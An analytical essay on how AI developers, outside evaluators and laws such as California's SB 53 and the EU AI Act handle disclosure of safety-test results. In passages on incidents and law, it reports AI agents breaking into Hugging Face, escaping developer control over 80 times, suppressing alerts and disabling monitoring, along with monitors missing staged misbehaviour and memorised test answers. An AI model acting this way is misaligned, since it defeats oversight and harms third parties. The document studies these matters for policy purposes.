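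The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has tried to set minimum conditions. According to Charnock and colleagues, these include full editorial control for the evaluator, disclosure and management of conflicts of interest, no significant commercial ties to the developer, and no payment that depends on the result. Accenture's other work for Anthropic would be hard to reconcile with the rule on commercial ties. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is also hard to reconcile with full editorial control, since Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, so the group promoting the standard has members who must themselves negotiate with the companies.

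AEF-1, the Forum's standard for evaluation conditions, includes questions about those conditions and about conflicts of interest. Outsiders know that SecureBio had four days with Astra because SecureBio answered these questions. The disclosure gave readers a good reason to treat a reassuring result with caution, though the standard did not get SecureBio any more time.

Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews and making them wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed or one of its competitors. Both measures have drawbacks in such a small field. Rotation discourages evaluators from becoming too friendly with the company, but each new team has to learn the company's systems from scratch. Where there are too few people to rotate, colleagues who do not work inside the company could review the findings instead.

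A company may still do nothing about a serious warning from an independent evaluator. METR's account of its first assessment at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for that situation, although Anthropic acted quickly on some findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators report first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases to the government. They accept that companies may be reluctant to agree to the last step while assessments are voluntary.

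## Risks and costs of disclosure, and ways to limit them

Companies have reasons other than avoiding embarrassment to limit what evaluators publish. A published test result can help an attacker, a competitor or an opponent in court, and it can mislead the public. Some of these risks come from the details of a test, such as its questions or the trick that defeated a safeguard, and others come from its conclusion. A company can often publish the conclusion without the details.

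### Details that help someone misuse a model

Publishing the correct answers to a test of a model's weapons knowledge could directly help an attacker, and a full account of a jailbreak would be what Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada calls a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". Biosecurity specialists also worry about attention hazards, where a report that a model is good at a dangerous task may give someone the idea of using the model for that task, even if the report contains no instructions.

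The best evidence that small details matter comes from computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes giving an Anthropic model only the public reference numbers of known software flaws and pointers to the code that fixed them. The model then wrote working attacks without help, a task that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. One attack took less than a day and cost under $2,000. In biology an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, and the concern about attention hazards seems to rest more on expert judgement than on known incidents.

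The industry's proposed remedy is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), which divides information about biology tests into three groups:

- The public gets the research question, the general method, the headline findings, human scores for comparison and the study's limitations.
- Trusted experts, including government agencies and other developers, also get detailed threat scenarios, full methods and the techniques that testers used to bring out the model's abilities.
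- Only people who need it to prevent harm get information about specific weaknesses in a particular model, its training data and private question sets. The developer can share a weakness more widely once it has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

Experts disagree about whether testers should publish their techniques. Many say they should, because a low score may only mean that the testers did not try very hard. As a compromise, testers could publish the number of hours they spent on testing.

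A more serious problem is that the amount of detail developers are expected to publish depends on the result. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Frontier Model Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Yet some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they mean that developers would publish more evidence for reassuring results than for alarming ones. Readers who knew the rules would treat a thin report as a sign of a bad result, so leaving out the details would not conceal the conclusion.

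### Trade secrets

Few test results reveal how a developer built its model. The risk of exposing trade secrets is greater when evaluators work inside the company, where they can see training methods, overhear conversations and learn how engineers approach problems. A competitor could then hire one of these evaluators. The September news report about Astra's design shows that such secrets leak, though nobody has shown publicly that an outside evaluator was responsible.

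American patent lawsuits offer one way to share secrets safely. As Charnock and colleagues explain, the other side reads the source code on the owner's secured computers and takes no copies, and every inspection is logged. Evaluators can also examine a small random sample of training data, since the data would benefit a competitor mainly in bulk. But evaluators may still remember good ideas they see despite these precautions, and very strict limits on access would stop them from following up on something unexpected.

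Model architecture is the hardest case because the confidential design may itself cause the safety problem. Suppose a new design hides more of a model's reasoning, and the company's monitors now catch 60% of staged misbehaviour instead of 80%. The company could give customers the information they most need by publishing both figures, while keeping the design confidential. However, an outsider would probably have to see the design to judge whether the next model will be worse, and even METR's agreement with Anthropic excludes architecture.

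### Published questions that spoil the test

Once test questions and answers are on the internet, a developer may train a later model on them, deliberately or not. The model can then recall the answers, and its score no longer predicts how well it would handle new problems. Carlini and colleagues saw signs of this when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in the Linux operating system, and in a few cases it referred to published walkthroughs. They therefore relied mainly on flaws that nobody had discovered yet, since a model cannot have memorised those. This works well in computer security, where software can quickly confirm many kinds of flaw, but confirming a new answer in biology might require a laboratory experiment.

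Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends publishing only some of a test's questions. If a model scores 85% on the published questions and 60% on hidden ones of similar difficulty, it was probably trained on the published ones. Testers can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in a published file and later check whether a model recognises it. But a developer could use the published questions to generate similar practice material, which might not contain the string. The department therefore thinks testers need to withhold a large share of the questions, though evaluators still disagree about how many.

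Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Project Zero could correct Meta's hacking scores only because Meta had released its tests. The department suggests that impartial bodies, including government test institutes, hold the secret questions so that someone other than the developer can check them. Developers could also publish a harmless test once it is too easy for models, since keeping it secret then has little benefit.

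### Documents that end up in court

If a developer is sued, a court can order it to hand over documents in which its own testers warned of the danger, which could help the plaintiff. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. Courts could also demand board minutes, incident reports or the unredacted version of a risk report.

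Companies that are trying to behave well could be discouraged from inviting outside evaluators if the assessments can be used against them in lawsuits. While these assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid creating such evidence by refusing them. Some companies may also write less down or test less. An evaluator can agree to tell the company about any legal demand for documents, where the law allows, and to ask the court for an order limiting who can read them. Such an order may keep the documents from competitors and the press, but not from the opposing party that requested them.

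Still, the Capital One case is a weak argument for secrecy, because the court obtained the consultant's report even though the bank had not published it. Concealing a bad result may even make a company look worse if the danger later harms its customers. Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers will largely have to accept these risks, because assessments are supposed to find problems.

### Results that spur rivals

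If a developer reveals that its unreleased model can do something alarming, its rivals learn that this is possible and that they are behind. They may spend more on catching up or shorten their safety testing.

There is little direct evidence about how often this happens. Results that Anthropic published in April 2026 might have had this effect. In a test using known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. By November, OpenAI had released models that met its own Critical threshold for cybersecurity. However, Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for these skills, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Any company working on better coding models would probably have produced models with similar skills without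 reading about Anthropic's results.

Developers advertise benchmark scores when they launch a model, which alerts rivals at least as effectively as a system card. The objection that disclosure alerts rivals is therefore strongest for a model that nobody outside the company knows about. The developer of such a model could tell a government test institute immediately and the public at release, but the public would then have less time to prepare.

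### Results that readers take as proof of safety

Charnock and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security" when the public hears only that a review took place. The laboratory game in which receivers were too trusting about withheld information suggests the worry is realistic. Published scores can also mislead, because readers can seldom compare them with another party's results. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark combinations in their collection had results from only one party.

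Developers can limit the risk of false reassurance by publishing more. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state what score would be strong evidence that a dangerous ability is absent, and whether they chose that score before the test. They also ask developers to describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean. But they warn that a report can meet their standard even if the tests are badly flawed, so a high mark for reporting could also falsely reassure readers.

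Many people will read only the headline, however carefully the developer explains the limits of the results. Withholding the results would not protect these people either, because someone who assumes a tested model is safe may well assume the same about a model with no published results.

### An invented result at four levels of detail

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a biosafety threshold as the point at which a model's biological abilities may require further assessment or stronger safeguards. In an invented example, a developer tests an unreleased model with 200 questions about why routine laboratory experiments failed, to see whether the model could give a novice the practical advice that an expert would. Before the test, the developer sets its threshold at 60%, the average score of 12 biologists with doctorates. The model answers 114 questions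 correctly, or 57%, so the developer concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold.

| What the developer shares | What a reader can check | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Full data, for a cleared evaluator | The questions, the answer key, the grading and every response | The whole test and how the developer ran it; in a real test, possibly dangerous answers |
| Score, method and human baseline | Whether the score supports the conclusion | How close the model comes to experts |
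| A statement that the model did not cross the threshold | Whether the developer then followed its own safety policy | Which side of the threshold the model is on |
| A statement that the developer ran the test | Whether it kept a promise to test | That it had a model ready to test, and roughly when |

The statement about the threshold answers the main question, but it would have been the same whether the score was 5% or 59%.

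A reader who knows the score and the number of questions can calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 64%. The 60% threshold is inside that range, so the developer's conclusion is much less certain than it sounds. Publishing the score reveals little to an attacker, who could try the model after its release.

The cleared evaluator finds a bigger problem. The developer had left a filter on, so the model refused to answer 16 questions, and the grader marked them as wrong. The model got 62% of the other 184 questions right, which is above the threshold. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which safeguards were active during a test. That might have given an alert reader a clue, but a developer that had not noticed the filter would not have listed it. The evaluator can report the mistake publicly without revealing any of the questions.

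### When a company could justify withholding the conclusion

Developers have good reason to withhold details of a safety test that would spread hazardous information, reveal trade secrets or make the test less reliable in future. These concerns usually don't justify withholding whether the model crossed a threshold, because that conclusion contains no test questions, attack instructions or details of the model's design.

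Naming the tested model can be risky when it has a serious weakness that nobody has fixed. If testers found that a simple trick made the model give dangerous help, publishing its name might be enough to send attackers looking for the trick. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving out the name in such a case, but it also accepts that naming a model that is already public may help outside security experts reduce the danger. Once the developer has fixed the weakness, this reason for withholding the name no longer applies.

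The concern about rivals also applies to a test's conclusion, because a competitor would want to know that a model had crossed a threshold. This might justify waiting until the model's release to publish the conclusion, provided that the developer tells a government test institute in the meantime.

A plaintiff could also use the conclusion in a lawsuit, but this is mainly a cost to the company, and people harmed by a product have a fair claim to evidence about it. The risk of a lawsuit therefore does not justify withholding the conclusion from the public. The risk of false reassurance does not justify it either, but it is a reason to publish the score and the limits of the test along with the conclusion.

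### Delayed publication and tiered access

Security researchers typically give whoever is responsible for a flaw 90 days to fix it before publishing it, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*. Anthropic adopted a similar rule for the software flaws that Mythos Preview found. By April 2026, the software's maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of these flaws. Carlini and colleagues therefore described some of them only in general terms and promised to publish the details within 135 days of reporting each one.

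By 2 November, Anthropic had told 680 open-source projects about 5,087 flaws that its Claude models had found in their software, and it knew of fixes for 629, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic has said that the bottleneck is how quickly people can check the reports and write the fixes. A company that waits for every fix may never publish, but publishing on a fixed date may expose people whose software is still vulnerable.

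In June the security company VulnCheck pointed out that ten findings had passed 90 days without Anthropic disclosing them, and that 168 more would reach that point within a month. This did not necessarily break the April promise, which allowed another 45 days. VulnCheck could check only because Anthropic had committed to a timetable. A disclosure date is even more important for test results, because developers often can't repair a dangerous ability, and a promise to publish after the fix could mean never publishing.

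Tiered access gives sensitive information to a limited group. Anthropic took this approach with its Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing, which let selected companies and open-source developers use the model to find flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* cites a Bloomberg report that a small group of unauthorised users still got access in April. Test results could leak in the same way, and every extra recipient adds to the risk. If each recipient had an independent 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with 20 recipients and 78% with 150.

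Sharing information with too small a group can leave out people who need it. Glasswing partners had originally asked for confidentiality agreements, but Anthropic later loosened these so that partners could share important findings more widely. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, regulators had privately pressed for this because the programme excluded most financial supervisors.

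### Announced redactions and proof that a result exists

McCaslin and colleagues use a sample question and answer from a biology test to show how a company could mark what it has removed. They black out the dangerous parts, give the approximate length of the longer gaps, and add that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can see what kind of task the model faced and how typical it was, while an attacker learns very little. However, a very specific label could give an attacker a clue.

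A company can also keep a document private and prove later that it already had it. It first publishes the document's hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. The same file always produces the same string, and in practice nobody can work out the file from the string or find a different file that produces it. When the company later publishes the document, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that the company had the document when it published the hash and has not changed it since. Carlini and colleagues did this for the unfixed flaws they mentioned.

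Anthropic now keeps a public list of these strings. According to its *About this dashboard*, it never removes a string, even if it later withdraws the finding. Without that rule, a company could publish strings for a favourable report and an unfavourable one, then reveal the favourable report and delete the other string. If a result is short, the company also needs to add random characters to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, if the file contained only the words "threshold crossed", anyone could hash those words and see that the strings matched.

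A hash doesn't prove what a file contains, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their file could be empty. An independent body can help by reading the file, though readers then have to trust that body. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show the details they leave out of a report to a third party, such as a government test institute, and include a statement from it in the report.

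Hashing and outside confirmation work better together. In the invented example, the developer could publish its 57% score, a statement from an evaluator who had read the full data, and separate hashes for the questions and the grading record. A year later, it could release the grading record and keep the questions secret. If the evaluator had missed the 16 refusals, anyone could then find them in the record.

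## What the law makes developers publish and what it sends only to officials

The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) already require the largest developers to assess the most severe risks from their models and report on them. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Senate Bill 315 in Illinois (SB 315) adds compulsory outside audits a year later. The table shows who receives which information under each law, and its last column covers the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026.

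| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Signed in September 2026; not binding |
| The public gets | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, under conditions | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments and results at release | Same as California | Same as California, in machine-readable form, plus a redacted audit report | No promised results |
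| Only officials get | Full framework and model report; incident reports | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Same as California | Same as California | Nothing specified |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | None |
| What the company can remove | From public summaries: details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets and details that would harm its cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Same as California | Same as California, including from the officials' copy of the audit | Nothing specified |
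| Who checks | The EU's AI Office | The attorney general, who can sue | A new state office and the attorney general | A yearly outside auditor and the attorney general | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | None |

### Which developers and which risks

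The state laws define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. But the laws also count later training, so another 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning would put the model over. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, so its rules would cover this model even without the reinforcement learning.

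Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer has to publish safety results only if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller developer must publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and must not make false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty section applies only to large developers. New York and Illinois copied this arrangement. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but earned little could therefore release a frontier model without publishing any safety results.

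The state laws also cover only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Anthropic's romance-scam test is well outside this definition, and a test of how much a model helps a human hacker who stays in charge is arguably outside it too.

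States can use other laws against harms the definition leaves out. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over dangerous medical advice, encouragement of suicide and other harms to chatbot users, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### What California makes public

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. The legislature set no thresholds itself. A developer must describe its approach to outside evaluation, but the statute does not clearly require it to hire an evaluator.

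By the time a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. A delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now appear to break the law.

The report covers only the assessments that the company carried out under its own framework, so a company whose framework requires few assessments can comply while reporting little. This also allows the problem that Polinsky and Shavell identified, in which a duty to disclose discourages a firm from testing.

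The statute does not define "summary" either. In the invented biology example, where a model scored 57% against a threshold of 60%, the developer could probably comply by stating that the model had not crossed the threshold. The text does not clearly require it to publish the score, the number of questions or the human baseline.

A company that redacts a published document has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. That is better for readers than OpenAI's terms for the test of its monitoring, under which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. However, a company writing a summary can leave a fact out, and then it has no redaction to explain.

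### What goes only to officials

The public report is due only at release, so a company can use a model internally for months before it has any duty to publish. Letting an outside evaluator test the model does not count as a release.

For this period, SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. Only staff with a specific need to know can read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Legislators justified the exemption by arguing that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

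Officials still see much less than one might expect, because the office receives a summary the company wrote. An evaluator with no legal power, such as METR in its work with Anthropic, can know far more about a model than the public body the developer must report to.

Developers must also tell the office about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. These reports are confidential too. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents, containing only anonymised and aggregated information.

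The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It isn't clear that OpenAI's agents caused such an incident when they broke into Hugging Face in July. No injuries were reported, and lawyers could argue about whether the cybersecurity test the agents were taking part in was designed to provoke deception. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July anyway and published its technical report in August. The public would have learned nothing about the attack from an SB 53 report alone.

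Employees can tell officials what a company leaves out. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of these incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists as recipients, so the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed after their contacts with METR and Redwood may not have had this protection for those conversations.

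### New York's rules and the Illinois audit

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law.

The differences are mostly in enforcement. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which set out the final version, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports, and large developers pay its costs. A developer can still ask for a different schedule for its internal-use summaries, but the office has to agree. The office can also add reporting or publication requirements by rule. It could, for instance, require companies to publish more about an incident afterwards, without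 waiting for the legislature to amend the law.

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass such a law and the first to require an outside audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying on what developers report about themselves.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require it to read them on site and take no notes. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture,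 which also promotes Anthropic's products, would be a good test of what counts as a financial interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the company can still redact it. A private auditor chosen by the company will therefore usually have seen more than the state. Another section exempts from public disclosure any unredacted audit report that officials hold, so legislators apparently thought officials might obtain one some other way.

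The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe. Suppose the auditor learns that the company's monitors miss a fifth of test attacks. If the company committed in its framework to catching 95%, the auditor has to report a deviation. But if it committed only to "appropriate monitoring", the auditor might find nothing wrong.

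### Full reports in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It makes them publish a summary of their training data but not their safety results.

The details are in a Code of Practice that the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

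Under the code, a company gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, its full safety framework and a full report on each model, normally by the time it releases the model in Europe. The report must explain the evaluations and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office gets the reasoning and evidence that an American state official would usually see only in summary.

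Companies have to publish summaries only if, and only as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They need not publish one for a model that is at least as safe as a comparable earlier model. The Future of Life Institute found no published dangerous-capability results for Mistral Large 3, for example. The AI Office may have a full report on that model, or the model may be too small to need one, but customers cannot tell which.

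The Commission has much stronger powers than the states. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers, up to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Under SB 53, California can recover at most $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company the law counts as large.

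### The federal government and the White House Accord

No federal law appears to impose comparable duties. Six companies promised in the White House Accord to have internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator and a board committee, but NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the agreement as nonbinding. A company can therefore agree on the scope of a review with its evaluator and keep the findings private, as OpenAI has done with Transluce's results on internal models. Illinois, by contrast, sets the minimum contents of the audit report, requires publication and can penalise a company that skips the audit.

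California and New York can accept reports filed under an equivalent federal rule in place of the incident reports their own laws require, though New York would still require copies. Illinois would let a federal rule replace its whole law only if that rule also required independent audits.

In a letter to California, OpenAI (2025) argued for relying on national bodies, writing that frameworks such as CAISI and the EU code can support safety reviews "that a state simply cannot do", including tests that need national security expertise. OpenAI is probably right about testing, but SB 53 does not require California to test anything, and CAISI cannot force a company to hand over a model or publish a result.

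### False statements and system cards

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

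The ban should also apply to blog posts and interviews, because it is not limited to the documents that the law requires. It gives legal support to one assumption in Grossman's unravelling argument, that a seller can be vague or silent but cannot lie. Readers have more reason to believe a voluntary claim about catastrophic risk if the attorney general can sue over a false one.

Many misleading results would still go unpunished. For example, Anthropic miscounted its staff survey and so published an inaccurate statement, but it could argue that the error was honest and that it was not material, since METR agreed with the overall conclusion. A developer that ran 20 tests and described only the best five would be at greater legal risk, at least if it implied that it had run no others.

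SB 53 also lets a company include the required information in a larger document, such as a system card. This saves the company from writing two reports, but it mixes voluntary and mandatory disclosures, and readers cannot easily tell them apart. For example, Anthropic could omit the number of scenarios in its sandbox test from its next system card without obviously breaking the law, and most readers would not know whether the law allowed the omission.

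### Have developers published more since January 2026?

The leading American developers still publish far more than summaries. But OpenAI and Anthropic were already writing long system cards before SB 53, so their 2026 cards are weak evidence that the law changed anything.

Meta is a better candidate for an effect of the law, because it published far more about Muse Spark in 2026 than it had about Llama 3.1. The timing fits, but Muse Spark is also a more capable model, and Meta may have had other reasons to publish more. No published study seems to have compared companies' reports before and after January 2026. A useful study would check whether reports improved more for models above the computing threshold than for those just below it.

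OpenAI describes the practices that the law requires in a document separate from its wider Preparedness Framework. Separating the two may be a sensible way to organise them, but it may also limit which of OpenAI's promises a state can enforce.

A dispute in February showed why a company might want such a limit. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). The model had reached the "high" level for cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards to stop such a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was ambiguous.

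The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published both the promise and information about the model. It could not sue OpenAI under SB 53, because only the attorney general can. Such disputes may lead companies to write either clearer or vaguer promises.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he brought claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, which can include violations of other statutes.

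The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalty section of SB 53 provides for neither. The state also seeks up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant. It could be much higher if the court counted every person who relied on a misleading statement.

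Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and uses its disclosures as evidence against it. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that the company assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint cites an October report in which OpenAI revealed that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. It also mentions that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps the state argue that the danger was foreseeable.

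The state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. Its complaint says the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which cites CyberScoop. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR reports is more than the company had disclosed publicly. The public learned the figure because an official sued. If officials had received it in incident reports, SB 53's confidentiality rules might have kept it secret.

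OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company cites its technical report, the independent report it commissioned and its new safeguards as proof of a "transparent effort". In August it had called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

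The deception claim is about OpenAI's reassurances, so a company that published its failures and promised only what it could deliver would be in a much better position on that claim, although the nuisance claim could still succeed. A cautious lawyer could still read the complaint as a reason to publish less, since OpenAI's candour about its failures is now part of the case against it. But silence would not have protected OpenAI, because Hugging Face knew it had been attacked.

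Officials elsewhere, including in states without a frontier AI law, have also pressed OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the state had joined a group of attorneys general asking the company for more information about the breach.

### Mandatory and voluntary disclosure compared

Mandatory reporting is most valuable when it applies to companies that would otherwise publish nothing. A law can bind companies that refuse to sign a pledge, but it is difficult to enforce against a company abroad. OpenAI told California in its letter that companies in China were unlikely to obey American state laws. Outsiders may not know whether a law applies to a company. Alibaba exceeds the revenue threshold, for example, so its duties in California depend on how much computing power it used, which a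 company need not reveal. California's Department of Technology has to consider whether outsiders can verify such facts when it recommends changes to the definitions.

The laws have done less to make results comparable. California's legislators wrote that reporting should be "mandatory, standardized, and objective", but SB 53 contains no standard format, and each company still chooses its own tests and thresholds. The machine-readable summaries in Illinois will make results easier to collect, but a 57% from one company still won't be comparable with a 57% from another that used different questions. A standard such as STREAM covers much more of the information a reader would need, but it is voluntary.

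Companies that are willing to publish also give more detail than the law requires. For example, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its bioweapon filters that a bare summary could have left out. For companies unwilling to publish, Europe's full reports are the most promising source of detail, though they go to officials.

The main gain in speed is that a large developer in California can no longer lawfully release a frontier model and publish its test results weeks later. The public still has no right to a warning while the company is using the model internally. The state laws also don't give people a right to be told about an incident, so OpenAI's voluntary announcement in July was faster and more useful to the public than anything SB 53 required.

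The law has a clearer advantage on truthfulness, because a false statement can now lead to a penalty and an Illinois auditor will be able to check a company's claims against its files. But a manager who fears a lawsuit may write a statement too vague to prove false. An outside evaluator with the right to publish can counter this better than a prosecutor, because the evaluator can add the missing detail.

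Voluntary disclosure can adapt faster than the law. A developer can publish a new kind of test in the week it discovers a new danger, while California's Department of Technology can only send the legislature recommendations once a year. New York's rule-making power is a useful compromise if the office has enough expert staff to use it. Companies can also weaken their voluntary commitments, as four did when they weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. SB 53 lets a large developer do this but requires it to publish the new wording and its reasons within 30 days.

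## What disclosure did in other industries

The American AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. Other industries have much longer records. Economists and doctors have studied what happened when drug trials stayed private and when restaurants, hospitals and water utilities had to publish their results. The evidence from aviation and driverless cars is more descriptive, but both industries have had to decide who should hear about things that went wrong.

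### Medicines and the trials doctors did not see

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. The company states in advance how it will measure success and later hands over the raw data. The FDA can therefore see failed trials and tell whether a company has switched to a more flattering measure, while doctors have mostly had to rely on medical journals.

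*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's trial records with the published literature for 12 antidepressants that the agency approved between 1987 and 2004. The trials involved 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published, in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
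|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. The FDA put the success rate at 51%. The articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective on average, with the exaggeration ranging from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. In the 11 misleading articles, the measure the company had originally chosen showed no significant benefit, so the article highlighted a different one. Nine of the 11 left out the original measure.

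Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the bad results or journals had rejected them, but the effect on doctors was the same.

The FDA had to decide whether each of the 12 drugs worked well enough to be sold, and it approved them all. A doctor weighing a drug's benefits against its side effects needed to know how well it worked, and the published record was wrong about that. Officials who receive AI test results may likewise be satisfied that a model is below a danger threshold, while a hospital or a bank choosing between two models needs the scores.

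This bias varies in strength. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* applied a similar comparison to 24 trials of another class of drugs and found only four unpublished. None of the four had a favorable result for the company, but with so few trials, the link between unfavorable results and non-publication was not statistically significant.

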